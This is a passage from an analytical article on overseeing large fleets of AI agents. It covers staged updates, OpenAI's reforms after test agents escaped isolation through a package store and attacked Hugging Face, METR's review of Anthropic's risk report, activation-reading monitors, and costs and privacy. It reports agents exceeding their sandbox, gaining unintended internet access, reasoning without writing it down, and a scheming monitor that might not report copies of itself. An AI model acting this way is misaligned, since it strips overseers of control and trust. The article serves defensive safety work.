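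**Staged updates.** Software companies often release an update to a small share of users first and check for problems before releasing it to the rest. For an AI fleet, a first group of fixed size would be better than a fixed share. As a fleet grows from a million agents to a hundred million, a one per cent share grows from 10,000 agents to a million, and a faulty update could do a great deal of harm in a group that large.

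The first group also has to be large enough to reveal the fault. Suppose an update raises the chance of defection to one in 2,000 per agent per day, and the two-stage monitor catches 81% of cases. With 10,000 agents in the first group, the chance of at least one real alert on the first day is 98%. With 1,000 agents, the chance is 33% on the first day and 94% within a week. So a developer can use a small group if it is willing to wait. Staged updates don't help with faults that come from outside the model, such as a broken approval form on a website that every agent uses.

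Using two companies' models as monitors protects against losing all monitoring at once, because a faulty update to one is unlikely to affect the other on the same day. It does much less to prevent both from missing the same difficult case, since models from different families make many of the same errors.

The monitors may also depend on the same records. Trajectory reviewers, pattern detectors and people all read the agents' logs, so one logging fault can disable all three layers. Rein argues that the systems that record and display agents' work should have the same protection as other security-critical systems. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own logs, and software that displays a transcript should treat it as untrusted. Current agents still seem to Rein fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, so developers may have some time to make these changes.

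### OpenAI's reforms

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In its August 2026 report, OpenAI says those safeguards would have detected the incident. It gives several pieces of evidence:

- Filters that screen dangerous hacking tasks would have flagged the model's answers in the test as unsafe.
- Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the trajectories that OpenAI tested.
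- The monitors of written reasoning that OpenAI had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

The last claim is the most important, because a day would have been long enough to stop the test. The results for auto-review are also encouraging, since a single flagged action could be enough to stop an agent. But OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it tested the safeguards on an attack that had already happened. It also says it used hindsight to improve its searches for this type of behaviour. A monitor will usually do better on the incident that prompted its design than on the next one. The report gives no false-alarm rate for these tests, so we can't tell how many other alerts the security team would have received that day.

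The claim about filters is true of OpenAI's products, but filters wouldn't have helped in the test because OpenAI switched them off to measure what the models could do. A test of hacking ability can't block all hacking, so tests like this have to rely on other layers, especially isolation.

Isolation failed in July because the package store gave agents a way around the other network controls. OpenAI now runs high-risk code in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that separate the code from the machine underneath. One set of network controls surrounds each sandbox, and another surrounds the whole group of machines. OpenAI also wants to prevent agents from changing their own network access limits. The report argues that every security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, because agents may find any single gap.

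Staff can also accidentally open gaps in the controls whenever they change a system, so a control that worked last month may not work today. OpenAI plans to have its own models continually try to break its controls, and is adding decoys that trigger an alert when an agent touches them. Reliability engineers similarly test backup generators regularly, because an unused safeguard can stop working without anyone noticing.

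The changes to incident response may matter more than better detection. Staff had received several warnings before the July attack, but each time testing continued or resumed. Under OpenAI's new rules, the monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff on call can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that stops a test automatically if nobody answers, and on tools to halt every run of a particular agent, task or type of work.

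This means someone now has to show that the test is safe to continue, whereas in June staff needed evidence from an alert that it was dangerous enough to stop. Contact between agents that aren't supposed to communicate will also become a reason to escalate, even when no single agent has done anything serious.

The new schedule still allows about an hour between detection and a pause. This is a great improvement for a test with a few thousand agents, but it would be slow for a fault that affected millions of customers' agents at once. The rule applies to OpenAI's own research, where pausing is much less disruptive than it would be for a hospital or a bank.

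### METR's review of Anthropic

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's "low" rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

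They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the low rating depends on agents being unable to do much harm, the risk could rise with the next model even if the monitoring stays the same. Every copy relies on this same limit, so losing it would raise the risk across the whole fleet at once.

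One of Anthropic's arguments, as thezvi summarises it, is that a model would have to think about a catastrophic plan so much before succeeding that monitors would catch it at least once. This argument gets stronger as the number of attempts grows. A monitor that catches only one attempt in ten has a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30 independent attempts. But catching one agent doesn't stop the others unless staff recognise what they have found and respond across the whole fleet. thezvi doubts that they would, because the warning sign might look like the milder misbehaviour that companies already detect and tolerate. This kind of monitoring also gives little protection against harms that one agent can cause on its first attempt.

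thezvi further objects that Anthropic didn't notice its models' unintended internet access until the incident at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic's later search was thorough, but it shows that the company could find such cases when it looked for them, rather than that its routine monitoring would have done so.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as fairly lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions.

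Outside reviewers may soon get better evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well people and monitors oversee its agents. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. The most useful figures for judging how risk scales would be the share of trajectories that monitors cover, the share of planted defections they catch and the time it takes to stop an agent, reported monthly alongside the number of deployed copies.

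### Monitors that read internal activity

Most current monitors depend on text, including the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. They work only as long as the model's important reasoning appears in that text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives reasons to think that models will write out less of it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

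This weakens part of the case for a low risk in August. Anthropic had argued that its models probably lacked strong covert capabilities. According to thezvi, it based this partly on how badly they reasoned without writing anything down, and it accepted that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mythos 5.2, released three months later, is much better at such reasoning than earlier models. The safety margin has therefore shrunk, though this doesn't mean that the model can plan a serious attack without writing anything down.

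Researchers can also examine a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it calculates as it processes text. These carry information from the words it reads to the words it writes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn activations into readable text. If an agent wrote "updating the supplier's record" while its activations translated to something like "the manager hasn't approved this", a monitor could flag the difference.

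Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind in production. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has moved towards this work because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text looks more practical. The team doesn't yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

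Such a monitor could still be worth adding because it uses different evidence. If a text monitor misses a defection because the agent didn't mention its plan, a monitor of activations might still catch it. The combined miss rate might then be closer to the product of the two monitors' miss rates, as it is for independent layers. Nobody has published how often the two kinds of monitor miss the same cases, and this overlap matters as much as the accuracy of either.

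A monitor that accurately reads a model's thoughts can still be misled if those thoughts are false. Mythos 5 mistakenly believed it was in a simulation, which would have misled monitors that read its reasoning and could equally mislead one that read its activations. A simple network rule against contacting outside systems would have worked whatever the model believed.

### Cost, privacy and shared flaws

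Having an AI model read a billion trajectories a day could take a substantial share of the computing power that the developer would otherwise sell, if the monitor is as large as the agent and reads every trajectory several times. The cost grows in proportion to the fleet, but so does the income, and the share stays small if a first monitor that uses little computing power selects the trajectories that a second one reads. If the first monitor uses 5% as much computing power as the agent, and the second uses as much as the agent but reads only one trajectory in 1,000, together they use 5.1% as much as the agent.

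Keeping 225 human reviewers at work every day of the week takes about 315 employees. At $150,000 each, they would cost $47 million a year, or about a hundredth of a cent per trajectory. Hiring and training enough of them as the fleet grows could be harder than paying them. Checks before an action also slow agents down, which is a good reason to reserve them for actions that could do serious harm.

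Privacy is a harder problem, because trajectories can contain medical records, legal advice or a company's plans, and customers may not want the developer to read them. Automated review reduces the intrusion. With two stages, a person reads only about one trajectory in 93,000. But 93% of those contain no defection, so strangers would still read about 10,000 trajectories a day in which the AI had not misbehaved. Customers' own staff could review the alerts instead and send the developer only the number of each kind. The developer could still detect a pattern across many customers, but would find it harder to work out the cause.

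Most of the published evidence avoids this problem because it concerns companies' monitoring of their own agents. In its risk report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use than from internal use, but is less confident that it can mitigate the risk from customers' use. In the report's headings, mitigation is "likely" for most of the internal threats listed and only "somewhat likely" for external ones. Results from monitoring internal agents may therefore be weak evidence of how well monitoring would work on the much larger number of copies that customers use.

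Finally, a monitor may have the same flaws as the agent it checks. OpenAI uses its most capable models as monitors, and a scheming model might not report another copy of itself. The best reply for now is that most known misbehaviour comes from agents trying too hard to finish a task, and the monitor hasn't been given that task. OpenAI also runs several monitors over each trajectory, including older models. The older models would help if a flaw appeared only in the newest one, but would help less if the flaw came from training methods or data that all the monitors share.

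Planted defections can reveal flaws of this kind if they resemble the defections that matter. They can't show how a monitor would behave if it had a harmful goal and recognised the test. To guard against that, a developer should rely more on safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as permissions, spending limits and separate networks, and should not deploy agents where they could take irreversible actions that those safeguards can't prevent.
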